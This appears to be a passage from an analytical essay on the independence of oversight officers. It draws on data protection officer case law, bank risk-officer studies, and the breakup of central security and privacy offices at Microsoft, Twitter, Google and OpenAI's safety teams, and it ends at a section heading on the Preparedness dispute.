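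Germany's Federal Labour Court then asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed a country to be this strict, and the CJEU said it did. The EU's own rule is narrower. It forbids ending a DPO's duties, putting her at a disadvantage or penalizing her only when the decision relates to how she does her job. The rule is meant to preserve her "functional independence", not to govern her whole employment. But even stricter national protection can't force a company to keep a DPO who lacks the necessary skills or doesn't do the work.

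| Why the company removes its DPO | EU minimum | German rule for a mandatory DPO |
|---|---|---|
| She objected to a product | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A genuine reorganization abolishes her post | Allowed | Forbidden in the Leistritz case |
| She lacks the skills or neglects the work | Allowed | Has to be possible |
| Her other duties create a conflict of interests | Allowed | Has to be possible |

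The reorganization row matters most for safety teams, since companies restructure often and rarely say they are doing it to remove a critic. Under the EU minimum, a DPO who suspects this has to show that the decision was connected to her work. In a Brussels Labour Court case described by Chambers, a dismissed DPO said he was fired because of that role, while his employer cited professional shortcomings. He received three months' salary for the loss of his protection. If other courts award similar sums, a large company could remove an inconvenient DPO for much less than the cost of delaying a profitable product.

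### Why a DPO may not decide how data is used

The CJEU considered the rule on conflicting duties in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). The employee chaired the elected works council at the chipmaker X-FAB. In 2015, X-FAB and related companies also made him their DPO. They dismissed him as DPO in December 2017 at the request of the state data protection regulator, and he sued to keep the role.

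The EU's Court of Justice saw no general objection to a data protection officer (DPO) having a second job. But a company can't give her duties that involve determining the "objectives and methods" of processing personal data, because she has to review those choices independently. National courts must decide each case on its facts, including how the company is organized. The court added that a national rule would defeat its own purpose if it kept a DPO in post after she had lost her independence through a conflict of interests.

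The case then went back to Germany, where the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2023), the Federal Labour Court, ruled against the employee because a works council decides why and how it uses personal data, and its chair represents it to outsiders. The court did not decide whether an ordinary council member could be a DPO.

By the same reasoning, a product manager who chooses what data an app collects can't be the company's DPO, and an embedded privacy engineer who sets how long data is kept probably can't either. The GDPR protects only the DPO, who has to stay out of such decisions, so the engineers who make them have no special protection if they annoy their manager.

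The data protection officer (DPO) can still shape the product. In the earlier example of a feature that lets teenagers share their location, she can ask why the app needs an exact position before anyone writes code. She can also point out that sharing only the neighborhood would carry less risk, and put her advice in writing. If the team disagrees, she can take the matter to top management and consult the regulator. The product manager still decides, but he knows that she has recorded a safer option.

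Like any other specialist, a data protection officer (DPO) has to hear about a feature early for her advice to influence it. The X-FAB ruling concerned the duties a company assigns to its DPO, and nothing in it suggests that she loses her independence because engineers often take her advice. She would have a conflict of interest if the team gave her the design decision, because she would later have to judge her own work.

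### What DPOs told their regulators

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, examined how this works in practice in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action. Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Twenty-five national authorities spent a year on the investigation (Kowalski, 2024, *EDPB Coordinated Enforcement Action*). They sent questionnaires to organizations and DPOs and received more than 17,000 replies.

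Most DPOs said they had the skills they needed, their tasks were clearly defined, and nobody instructed them on how to do their work. But the regulators also found organizations that had no DPO although the law required one, and DPOs who had too little time or money, had conflicts of interest, or did not report to top management. The GDPR expressly regulates all of these matters, and it had applied for more than five years by then.

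The survey is large but has serious weaknesses. Each authority chose whom to ask, and some changed the agreed questions slightly, according to Inside Privacy, so comparisons between countries are unreliable. Respondents were also reporting their own compliance to the bodies that can fine them, which probably made their answers more favorable. And a DPO can be free from instructions because nobody pays attention to her, so questions about her position don't measure how often her advice changed a product.

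### Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026

Legal protection can be repealed. Germany has long required more companies to appoint a data protection officer (DPO) than the EU does. On December 4, 2025, the chancellor and the heads of the German states decided to abolish this national requirement and rely on Article 37 of the GDPR alone. BvD, the German association of DPOs, objected in *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025) that companies would keep all their other data protection duties, and that management would become responsible for them and have to pay for legal advice. BvD's members have an interest in keeping the requirement, but BvD is right that the other duties would remain.

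The plans grew in 2026. In July, Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* that the governing coalition wanted blanket exemptions from data protection rules for small and medium-sized companies. In December, de lege data (2026) criticized the Interior Ministry in *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* for striking out the duty to appoint a DPO while keeping quiet about the consequences.

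The strict German rule that protected the DPO at Leistritz from dismissal applies only where the law requires a company to have a DPO. If a company no longer has to appoint one but keeps its DPO voluntarily, that person would have only the EU's weaker minimum protection and could lose the job in a reorganization.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to digital laws. One change would streamline impact assessments, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. These assessments are one of the main occasions on which a DPO gives advice, so changing them could affect her influence even if her legal position stays the same. Courts are also still working out what that legal position is. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2025) submitted its views in a case from Liechtenstein about the ban on dismissing a DPO for doing her job.

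### Measuring the strength of a bank's risk office

Banking offers better evidence about results, because large American banks publish details of how they organize risk management and their losses show up in their stock prices. The counterpart of the DPO is the chief risk officer, who oversees the risks that traders and lenders take across the bank. She usually depends on the board and the chief executive for her standing, much as the compliance officers under Facebook's order depend on a board committee.

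Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk offices of 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. These held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the score combined six measures:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether she was an executive officer;
- whether she was among the five highest-paid executives;
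- how her pay compared with the chief executive's, leaving out stock and options;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli combined these measures into a score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that picks the weights that capture as much of the variation among banks as possible. They therefore didn't have to decide whether pay mattered more than meetings. They assumed that risk officers outside the top five executives earned just less than the fifth, because companies disclose pay only for the top five.

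The title of chief risk officer was a weak signal by the time of the crisis. In 2007, 97% of the banks had a chief risk officer, but only 28% had one among their five best-paid executives.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's risk by its average stock market loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which they call tail risk. The average across banks was 4.7%. When they compared each bank with itself from 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in the score (a typical distance from the average) was followed by tail risk about 13% lower the next year, or roughly 4.1% instead of 4.7%. When they also compared banks with one another, tail risk was about 5% lower.

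In Ellul and Yerramilli's separate analysis of the financial crisis, banks whose scores in 2005 and 2006 were one standard deviation higher had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and better profits. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against reading too much into the size of these estimates, which don't account for every lasting difference between banks.

Before the crisis, Wells Fargo scored 1.27 for the strength of its risk office and JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18, while Citigroup, which later needed a government rescue, scored 0.48. But Wachovia scored 0.83, well above the 2006 average of 0.66, and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo. It's also unclear whether strong risk offices kept banks out of risky mortgage securities, because the link between the two disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately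 more of those securities.

### Do cautious banks choose strong risk officers?

A cautious board might both avoid risky loans and hire a powerful risk officer. The officer would then look effective even if she changed nothing. But a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a strong risk officer, which could make her look less effective than she is.

Comparing each bank with itself controls for caution that stays constant over time, but a bank can become more cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for something that strengthened a bank's risk office without directly affecting its later risk. Risk offices grew stronger across the industry after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, so they used the rise in scores at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000 to predict each bank's own score from 2001 on. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail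 risk. The result also held in a separate test that accounted for each bank's risk in earlier years.

This clever approach assumes that banks of similar size didn't share some other change that made them safer. A major banking law passed in 1999, for example, may have affected large and small banks differently. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both explanations apply and are hard to separate. They conclude only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result.

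They also found that the banks with the heaviest losses in 1998 had weaker risk offices in the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. By contrast, privacy officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that scandals had given them more power. A loss or scandal may give specialists more power only if it changes what the organization's leaders want.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the risk officer and how much from the board. When Ellul and Yerramilli measured the two separately, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee, while higher profits were associated with a well-paid risk officer. Over the longer period, neither measure alone had a clear link to tail risk when they compared each bank with itself in different years.

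### When the law requires a risk officer

Research on mortgage lenders is consistent with the main result. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, who found fewer defaults on loans from lenders whose risk managers earned a larger share of top executives' pay. Later work on compulsory appointments is much less encouraging.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used the law as a natural experiment in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019). They compared banks that had to create these roles and committees with banks that already had them, before and after the change. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below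 it.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports the results of 120 statistical tests on data from 2005 to 2018. Of these, 3% showed significantly lower risk, 14% showed significantly higher risk, and the rest showed no significant effect. The evidence on committees is stronger than the evidence on risk officers, because too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to test the risk officer requirement in the same way.

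This doesn't contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, because a law can create a post more easily than it can make executives listen to the person who holds it. The law affected banks that had not wanted a risk officer or committee, and they could comply by appointing someone with a modest salary and little access to the chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli's score, by contrast, rises with pay, rank and the frequency of meetings.

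A bank's risk committee may not aim to reduce risk. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues also found that setting one up doesn't lower a bank's risk on average, but they argue that it can still be valuable to the bank. Banks make money by taking risks, so a good risk office could help a bank take more of the risks it wants. Safety work differs because the people harmed are often outside the company.

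Powerful risk officers can also make things worse. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, linked the appointment of chief risk officers to banks' growing use of new and complex derivatives before the crisis. They suggest that many of these officers wanted to maximize profit for a given level of risk. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that they "rebranded themselves" and cut banks' safety margins. Other managers may also have become less careful because someone else was now responsible for risk. The officers had high rank and sat outside the trading desks, but their independence from traders did not prevent this form of capture. However, Pernell and colleagues measured what banks held, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli measured what banks lost on bad days. Both findings could hold if banks with strong risk officers held more derivatives but managed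 them better.

### What protection leaves to trust and access

In principle, a protected DPO can give unwelcome advice and take it to top management without risking her job. She may still have a small budget, low pay and a chief executive who never reads her reports. A strong bank risk officer has the pay and rank that the DPO may lack, but no comparable legal protection if a new chief executive wants to replace her with someone more agreeable.

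Bank risk officers and data protection officers (DPOs) also differ in what they may do. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes two ways bank risk officers sought influence. Some wanted to be expert advisers in important business decisions, while others wanted the bank to use risk measures when it judged its units' performance. The second approach gives a risk officer influence over traders' incentives even when she isn't present. A DPO can recommend similar measures for product teams, but the X-FAB ruling limits how far she can run the business herself.

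Neither legal nor board protection guarantees that an officer hears about problems early. Ellul and Yerramilli's score doesn't measure whether risk staff sat with traders or whether traders spoke openly to them. The GDPR requires organizations to involve the data protection officer in a timely manner, but she can hardly insist on this for a project she doesn't know exists. She still depends on someone in the product team, who has none of her protection, to tell her about it.

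## What happened when central offices were broken up

Companies sometimes dissolve a central office and move its specialists into other parts of the business. Microsoft did this with its security group in 2014. At Twitter, the heads of privacy, security and compliance resigned within about a day in November 2022. Google decided in 2024 not to replace its chief privacy officer. For each company, it helps to ask what the office could do before the change, where its people and powers went, how the company explained the change, what happened next, and what else could have caused that outcome.

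### How Microsoft's security group worked

In a 2002 email, Bill Gates told every Microsoft employee that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security." The company made a central group called Trustworthy Computing responsible for carrying this out. Scott Charney, a former Justice Department lawyer, joined soon afterwards and later led it.

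The group's main tool was the Security Development Lifecycle, a series of steps that Microsoft made mandatory for most of its products in 2004. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped create it, explained the steps in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). When a project began, the central security team assigned it an adviser. During design, engineers built a threat model, which listed what an attacker might want, how they could reach it and what would stop them. If the product opened email attachments, for example, the engineers had to consider a malicious file that would run as soon as somebody previewed it. Engineers then used software to search their code for dangerous patterns and fed the program malformed data to see whether it broke. Before release, the central team did a final security review.

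Under a later company guide, *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (2010), an adviser who couldn't reach a compromise with the product team during that review could not approve the product. The team then had to fix the problem or ask executives to decide. Microsoft's advisers therefore had early access, a way to escalate and the power to delay a launch.

Lipner and Howard thought the process worked. Microsoft published 24 bulletins about serious flaws in Windows Server 2003 in its first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. A company's count of its own known flaws is imperfect evidence because it depends on how hard people look for them. Still, it measures the product, unlike most research on privacy offices.

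### Where the group went in 2014

In September 2014 Microsoft laid off about 2,100 people, including an undisclosed number from Trustworthy Computing, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014). The layoffs were part of a plan to cut about 18,000 jobs, or 14% of the workforce. Trustworthy Computing's remaining staff moved to the Cloud and Enterprise Division or the legal department.

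Most of the team stayed at the company after the group was broken up. According to SecurityWeek, John Lambert, the group's general manager, said that the development process, the staff who tested products by attacking them, and the center that handled reports of flaws were "just under a new roof."

Charney explained the move into the cloud division in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014). He wrote that the old process suited boxed software released every three years, but engineers now updated cloud services constantly and sometimes tested changes on live systems. He thought some central tools and oversight were still necessary but no longer enough. The move would let his staff embed themselves among the engineers who mattered most for security and make decisions faster. He added that he was "the architect of these changes" and that they didn't reflect any loss of commitment.

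This argument is sensible, and Kaplan and Mikes gave a similar reason for embedding risk managers at a bank, where a single deal can change the risks. But Charney also wanted a "more lean and efficient" organization, and he was writing days after the layoffs. An executive who stays at the company probably wouldn't publicly say he had lost an argument about his own group.

Charney's team kept its company-wide responsibility for the development process but lost its separate position. The people who decided whether a cloud product was secure enough now worked for the division that sold it, and they had to enforce the same rules on Windows and Office, which were outside that division. Microsoft also moved the privacy specialists into engineering and legal teams, separating them from the security specialists. These changes removed none of the team's formal powers, but may have made them harder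 to use.

### The stolen signing key

Nine years later, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts at 22 organizations. The victims included the U.S. commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the break-in "should never have occurred."

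The hackers had a signing key, which a computer system uses to mark a login as genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Its staff replaced such keys by hand, but they stopped in 2021 after a large outage, and the company had not finished building an automatic system. No alert warned anyone that an old key still worked. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts too.

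The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion when it noticed unusual activity in a log that was available only to customers who paid extra. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation for the theft of the key. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence for an important part of this explanation, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

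The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company had drifted from Gates's 2002 instruction. It recommended that the chief executive and directors oversee security reforms themselves, and that Microsoft consider pausing new features until it had made substantial improvements.

The board's findings on Microsoft's culture don't mention the 2014 reorganization, so any link between the two is an inference, but there is some reason to suspect one. Microsoft stopped key replacement without a substitute, which is the kind of decision a strong security office should challenge. Its systems also used several pieces of software to check whether a login was genuine, which made it harder to apply the same rules everywhere. A central office is well placed to fix such inconsistencies because no single product team is responsible for them.

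But the board also traced the weakness to a time before the breakup. Hackers had attacked login systems in two well-known campaigns in 2009 and 2011, and other large cloud companies redesigned their systems in response. Microsoft did not do enough, even though Trustworthy Computing remained a separate group for at least three years after the second campaign. Microsoft's development process was also designed mainly to keep flaws out of new software, while this failure was in running an old service. Charney had warned about that limitation in 2014. The group might therefore have missed the problem even if it had survived unchanged.

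A case ProPublica reported in 2024 shows more about who won disputes after the breakup. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, said he spent years warning colleagues about a weakness in a product that companies used to log in to cloud services. The center that handled reports of flaws decided the weakness didn't count as a vulnerability, because an attacker would first need to break into a customer's server. Product managers resisted Harris's suggested workaround, partly because it could hurt the company's chances of winning government business. Russian hackers later used the weakness in the SolarWinds attacks, which reached several federal agencies. Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was its highest priority.

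Harris knew about the problem early and raised it repeatedly, but he couldn't win the argument for an urgent fix. The central response center still existed, but it had agreed that no urgent fix was necessary. We don't know whether it would have decided differently before 2014.

### Microsoft puts security deputies in its divisions

Microsoft had already started a security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In May 2024, weeks after the board's report came out, Charlie Bell, then head of security, announced that the company would place deputy chief information security officers in its product divisions. They would work with a central chief information security officer, and senior executives would review progress every week. By September 2024 there were 13 deputies, who sat on a governance council. Microsoft kept specialists close to the engineers and rebuilt a center that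 could support them, rather than returning to the arrangement it gave up in 2014.

Microsoft also tied executives' pay to security. Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have earned. His total pay still rose to $79 million that year, mostly because of stock.

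Every employee's performance review now covers security as well. Separate security staff can't, by themselves, remove a product manager's financial reason to resist delays. When the manager's pay depends partly on security, a delay requested by an embedded specialist can also help the manager's bonus.

In April 2025, Microsoft reported that five of the program's 28 objectives were nearly complete and that it had made significant progress on another 11. It said one standard piece of software now checked 90% of the login tokens for its own applications, which directly addresses the inconsistency the board criticized. It had also moved the system that signs consumer logins to better-protected machines. Microsoft reported that 92% of employees' main work accounts used a phishing-resistant login method at that point, and more than 99% did by November 2025.

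These improvements are useful, but they are also the easiest kind to count. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that executives whose bonuses depend on security will concentrate on whatever the company measures, and a count of protected accounts doesn't show whether a security deputy can delay a profitable product. Microsoft also produced the figures itself, and the review board can't check them because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

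Serious failures have continued too. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix proved incomplete. A company with Microsoft's range of products will always have some serious flaws, so one failure doesn't show that the new arrangement is worse than the old one.

### What Twitter's privacy and security officers could do

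Twitter's officers had stronger legal backing than Microsoft's. The company had been under an FTC consent order since 2011, after hackers got into its internal systems. The government later accused it of breaking that order by using phone numbers and email addresses for advertising after telling users it collected them for security. Twitter paid $150 million in May 2022 and accepted a stricter order.

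A privacy office backed by a consent order had therefore already failed to prevent a serious problem. According to the government, the misuse lasted from 2013 to 2019. The *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) from X Corp., formerly Twitter, points out that the company discovered the misuse itself and disclosed it voluntarily.

The new order required Twitter to assess the risks of every new or modified product and add suitable safeguards before launch. Twitter also had to restrict access to users' data and pay for regular outside assessments. A Data Governance Committee interpreted the company's data policies and changed them where necessary to comply with the order.

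### Twitter in November 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022. Eight days later the company laid off about half its staff. On November 9 and 10, the last three members of its Data Governance Committee resigned: Lea Kissner, who ran information security, Damien Kieran, who ran privacy, and Marianne Fogarty, who ran compliance.

In a resignation email, Kissner complained of "great personal risk based on company decisions by new leadership," according to *Musk's conduct in spotlight of US FTC privacy probe of X* (Swift, 2024), a report on transcripts that a court unsealed. Kissner said the new leaders had ignored warnings about cutting the privacy and security staff. Kieran lost 15 or 16 people, about half his team, within a few weeks.

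The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) gives the clearest account of what this did to the company's safeguards, drawing on sworn testimony. Twitter's program consisted of many controls, such as a regular check on who could open a database of phone numbers, and each control was supposed to have an owner who made sure it happened. Kieran testified that after the departures, about 37% of the privacy controls had no owner. Kissner said that about half of the security controls had none, and that the protections around product launch reviews had been effectively dismantled.

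During these same days, the company launched a new version of Twitter Blue that let anyone buy a verification mark. Kieran said that the privacy and security review didn't follow the normal process because the product team was working so fast. Andrew Sayler, the director of security engineering, testified that his team had recommended ways to stop people from buying a mark to impersonate someone else, but that the company didn't follow some of this advice. Impersonators soon appeared, and Twitter suspended the service a day after launching it.

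Twitter Blue launched on November 9, when the three officers were only just leaving, so their departure does not explain the launch. The central office had spotted the risk of impersonation, and Kissner had warned Musk and his lawyer, Alex Spiro, but Musk went ahead anyway. The layoffs had weakened the review, but a full staff might not have persuaded him either.

### Who took over certification

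In a note quoted by Legal Dive, a Twitter lawyer warned staff that the legal department would "have to shift the burden to engineers," who would certify for themselves that their work met the FTC's requirements. The lawyer thought this would expose engineers to a huge amount of personal and legal risk. Another memo tried to reassure employees that complying with the FTC order was the company's obligation and liability, Fortune (2022) reported.

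The note describes a plan, and the testimony doesn't show how many engineers went on to certify anything. The court record shows that Musk personally took over supervising the privacy and security program. He met the remaining specialists late in the evening on November 10. Seth Wilson, who managed Twitter's response to security threats, asked whom to tell about an incident now that both chiefs had gone. Musk told him to "just go straight to me" and said that he was the single person responsible.

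Specialists could take a complaint directly to the chief executive, with no managers in between, but he was often the one who had ordered the work. Wilson saw a text message in which Musk directed that an assistant get immediate access to certain systems and that anyone standing in the way be fired. Wilson thought the access went beyond what the assistant's job required.

Even so, the remaining staff sometimes prevailed. In December Musk wanted to give an outside journalist full access to Twitter's systems. Longtime security employees worried that this would expose users' private information, so they arranged for colleagues to look things up for the journalist instead. They succeeded because they understood the systems and could offer a safer way to get most of what Musk wanted. They had less success the same month, when Musk ordered staff to move servers to another data center within weeks.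 That didn't leave time to wipe the servers first, which company policy required.

This testimony has limits because the witnesses were former employees, some of whom had quit in protest, and the Justice Department chose the passages that helped its case. But the witnesses spoke under oath about events they had seen, and their accounts largely agree.

### The order outlasts the officers

Ernst & Young, the accounting firm Twitter had hired to assess its program, resigned in February 2023. David Roque, a partner at the firm, testified that its main contact at Twitter had changed six times in two months and that the company kept saying it lacked the staff to help. He also said that before the firm began its assessment, FTC officials had suggested what they expected it to find. Twitter, now called X, argued that this showed bias and asked a federal court to end or change the settlement.

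The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused X's request in November 2023. Its *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) sets out both sides of Roque's testimony, but the court decided on legal grounds. X's duties came from the FTC's own order, so ending the court settlement would not have removed them.

X did rebuild its program, hiring a new global head of privacy and a new assessor, FTI Consulting. According to X's petition, FTI found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025 and concluded that the program covered all relevant areas. This is better evidence than a company's own praise, because the order bars assessors from relying mainly on what managers say. But X paid FTI and chose which findings to quote, and the period assessed began more than six months after the officers resigned.

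X has now petitioned the FTC to end the order altogether, or at least by the end of 2026. It argues that everyone responsible for the original failures has left, that other laws already require the same protections, and that compliance has cost nearly $17 million. The FTC (2026) asked for public comments in June. Opponents of the petition replied in a letter, published in July by Senator Markey's office (2026), that a company can't escape its privacy obligations by changing its name.

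X's recovery makes it harder to claim that breaking up an office does permanent damage. It also suggests that the order was useful. The FTC began asking about the departures within two weeks of the takeover, and the company had to find a new assessor when the first one left. Without the order, X might still have rebuilt the program to satisfy European law, but outsiders would know far less about the months when nobody was responsible for many of the safeguards.

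### Google does not replace its chief privacy officer

Forbes reported in June 2024 that Keith Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, would leave that fall after 13 years and that the company didn't plan to replace him. Its head of competition law was also leaving. The departures came during a reorganization that moved more privacy work into product teams. Google said the changes would increase the number of people working on regulatory compliance across the company.

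More staff working closer to the products could be an improvement. Former employees told Waldman that Google's privacy team had often worked apart from engineers and checked designs only at the end. But who would set the specialists' pay and who would settle disputes between them and product managers matter more than the number of staff, and Google did not publicly explain either.

Google still had obligations under a 2011 settlement with the FTC, which requires it to run a privacy program for twenty years, name one or more employees responsible for it, and submit to regular outside assessments. The company can abolish the title of chief privacy officer as long as someone is in charge of the program, but that person could have a much lower rank than Enright did.

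Google's parent company, Alphabet, has since agreed to add senior-level oversight. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Alphabet would spend $500 million over ten years on compliance to settle a shareholder lawsuit. The agreement calls for a board committee on risk and compliance, a group of senior vice presidents who report to the chief executive, and another that brings together product managers and compliance experts. The lawsuit was about competition law, so these bodies may do little for privacy, but they could give specialists in product teams somewhere to take disputes.

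No public evidence shows whether the 2024 change made Google's products better or worse for privacy. Texas won a $1.375 billion privacy settlement from the company in May 2025, but the state had sued in 2022 over conduct from when Google still had a chief privacy officer.

### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of a breakup

All three companies changed other things at the same time.

| Case | What disappeared | What survived | What else changed |
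|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2014 | The group's position outside the product divisions, and some of its staff | The mandatory development process, the testers and the response center | 18,000 job cuts and a move to cloud services |
| Twitter, 2022 | Three senior officers, about half the privacy team, and owners for many controls | The consent order, outside assessments and some experienced staff | A new owner, and the loss of half of all employees |
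| Google, 2024 | The chief privacy officer's post | The duty to run a privacy program, and specialists in product teams | A wider reorganization of legal and compliance work |

Twitter provides the strongest evidence of harm, because the controls lost their owners within weeks and witnesses could explain why. But most of the damage seems to have come from losing so many people so quickly. Most controls could have kept their owners if Twitter had moved all its privacy staff into product teams instead of losing them. Musk's attitude also mattered, and reorganizing the privacy office would not have changed it.

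Microsoft's case is closer to a real test of dispersal, since most of the staff and procedures survived. But the intrusion came nine years after the breakup, and part of the weakness was older than the breakup. The case shows that a company can keep a respected procedure and still neglect security. To recover, Microsoft added senior people in the divisions, strengthened the central office and gave executives a financial reason to listen. It did all this at about the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped most.

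The well-known cases probably make breakups look more dangerous than they are. Investigators examined Microsoft and Twitter because something had gone wrong. A company that dispersed its central office without trouble would not have faced a review board or depositions.

The companies' own launch records would be better evidence. Microsoft could count how often a final security review delayed a product before and after 2014, and how often executives overruled the adviser. If delays became rarer while products contained as many serious flaws as before, the advisers had probably lost influence, even though they followed the same procedure.

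## OpenAI's move of safety teams into its research organization

OpenAI has closed or moved several safety teams since 2023. The largest change came in July 2026, when it put its safety staff under an executive who is also responsible for research. Within weeks, the company had to decide whether to slow down a model that might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Its decision is an early test of how much influence safety staff have inside a research organization.

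### Three teams that OpenAI closed

In 2023 OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and divided the work among three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, and Preparedness assessed their dangers. Superalignment looked for ways to control future AI systems much smarter than people.

Superalignment began with more standing than most safety teams have. One of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company promised the team 20% of its computing power. But Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike had been disagreeing with the company's leaders and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get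 enough computing power.

OpenAI has not published figures showing how much of the promised 20% the team received. A team that is promised resources has little authority if someone else still controls them. John Schulman, a co-founder who led the company's alignment work, left for Anthropic, a rival, that August.

The AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, gave advice and worked on policies to prepare OpenAI and society for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage resigned in October 2024. The team's economic research went to OpenAI's chief economist, and its other staff joined various teams.

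By then, many of the company's AGI safety researchers had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that roughly half had gone. He described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

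OpenAI started its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. The team did different work from Superalignment, though The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, it had seven employees, whose job was to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI moved them to other teams in early 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The closure is therefore weak evidence about what happened to technical research on controlling AI.

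It isn't publicly clear whom AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment reported to, or whether either team changed a release. Each team depended heavily on its leader, and neither continued after its leader left the role.

### How Safety Systems came under research

Safety Systems survived all of this, but it moved further from the chief executive. In *Leadership updates* (2025), OpenAI gave Mark Chen, its chief research officer, responsibility for pushing "the frontier in capability and safety". According to Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, later gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising money and building data centers, and Chen took over safety.

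In July 2026 Chen placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Jain now reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, so a safety dispute has to go through two research executives before it reaches Altman.

In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, Chen's main argument to staff was that much faster model training and much shorter release cycles had given OpenAI "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." He told Wired that safety work should be part of developing frontier models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

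There is a good argument for giving safety teams early access to models. A six-week safety review takes up less than a quarter of a six-month release cycle but almost half of a three-month one, so executives will press harder to shorten it as releases speed up. Some problems are also easiest to fix during training, when researchers can still change what a model learns to do. A safety specialist who first sees a finished model can add filters and restrict access, but she may have to accept behaviors the model has already learned.

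According to The Next Web's summary, critics argued that a safety team inside research has less structural independence and less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left.

The critics' argument depends on what happens when Glaese's two responsibilities conflict. When Altman oversaw safety directly, safety leaders could take a disagreement with research to him. Glaese can now settle many of these disagreements herself, and Altman may never hear about them. But if she takes a risk seriously, she can change the research without first persuading another department.

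Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a reason to worry about this combination, because research progress is easier to measure than harm avoided. The risk depends largely on whether Glaese and Chen would lose money or standing by delaying an AI model, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it evaluates or pays them.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

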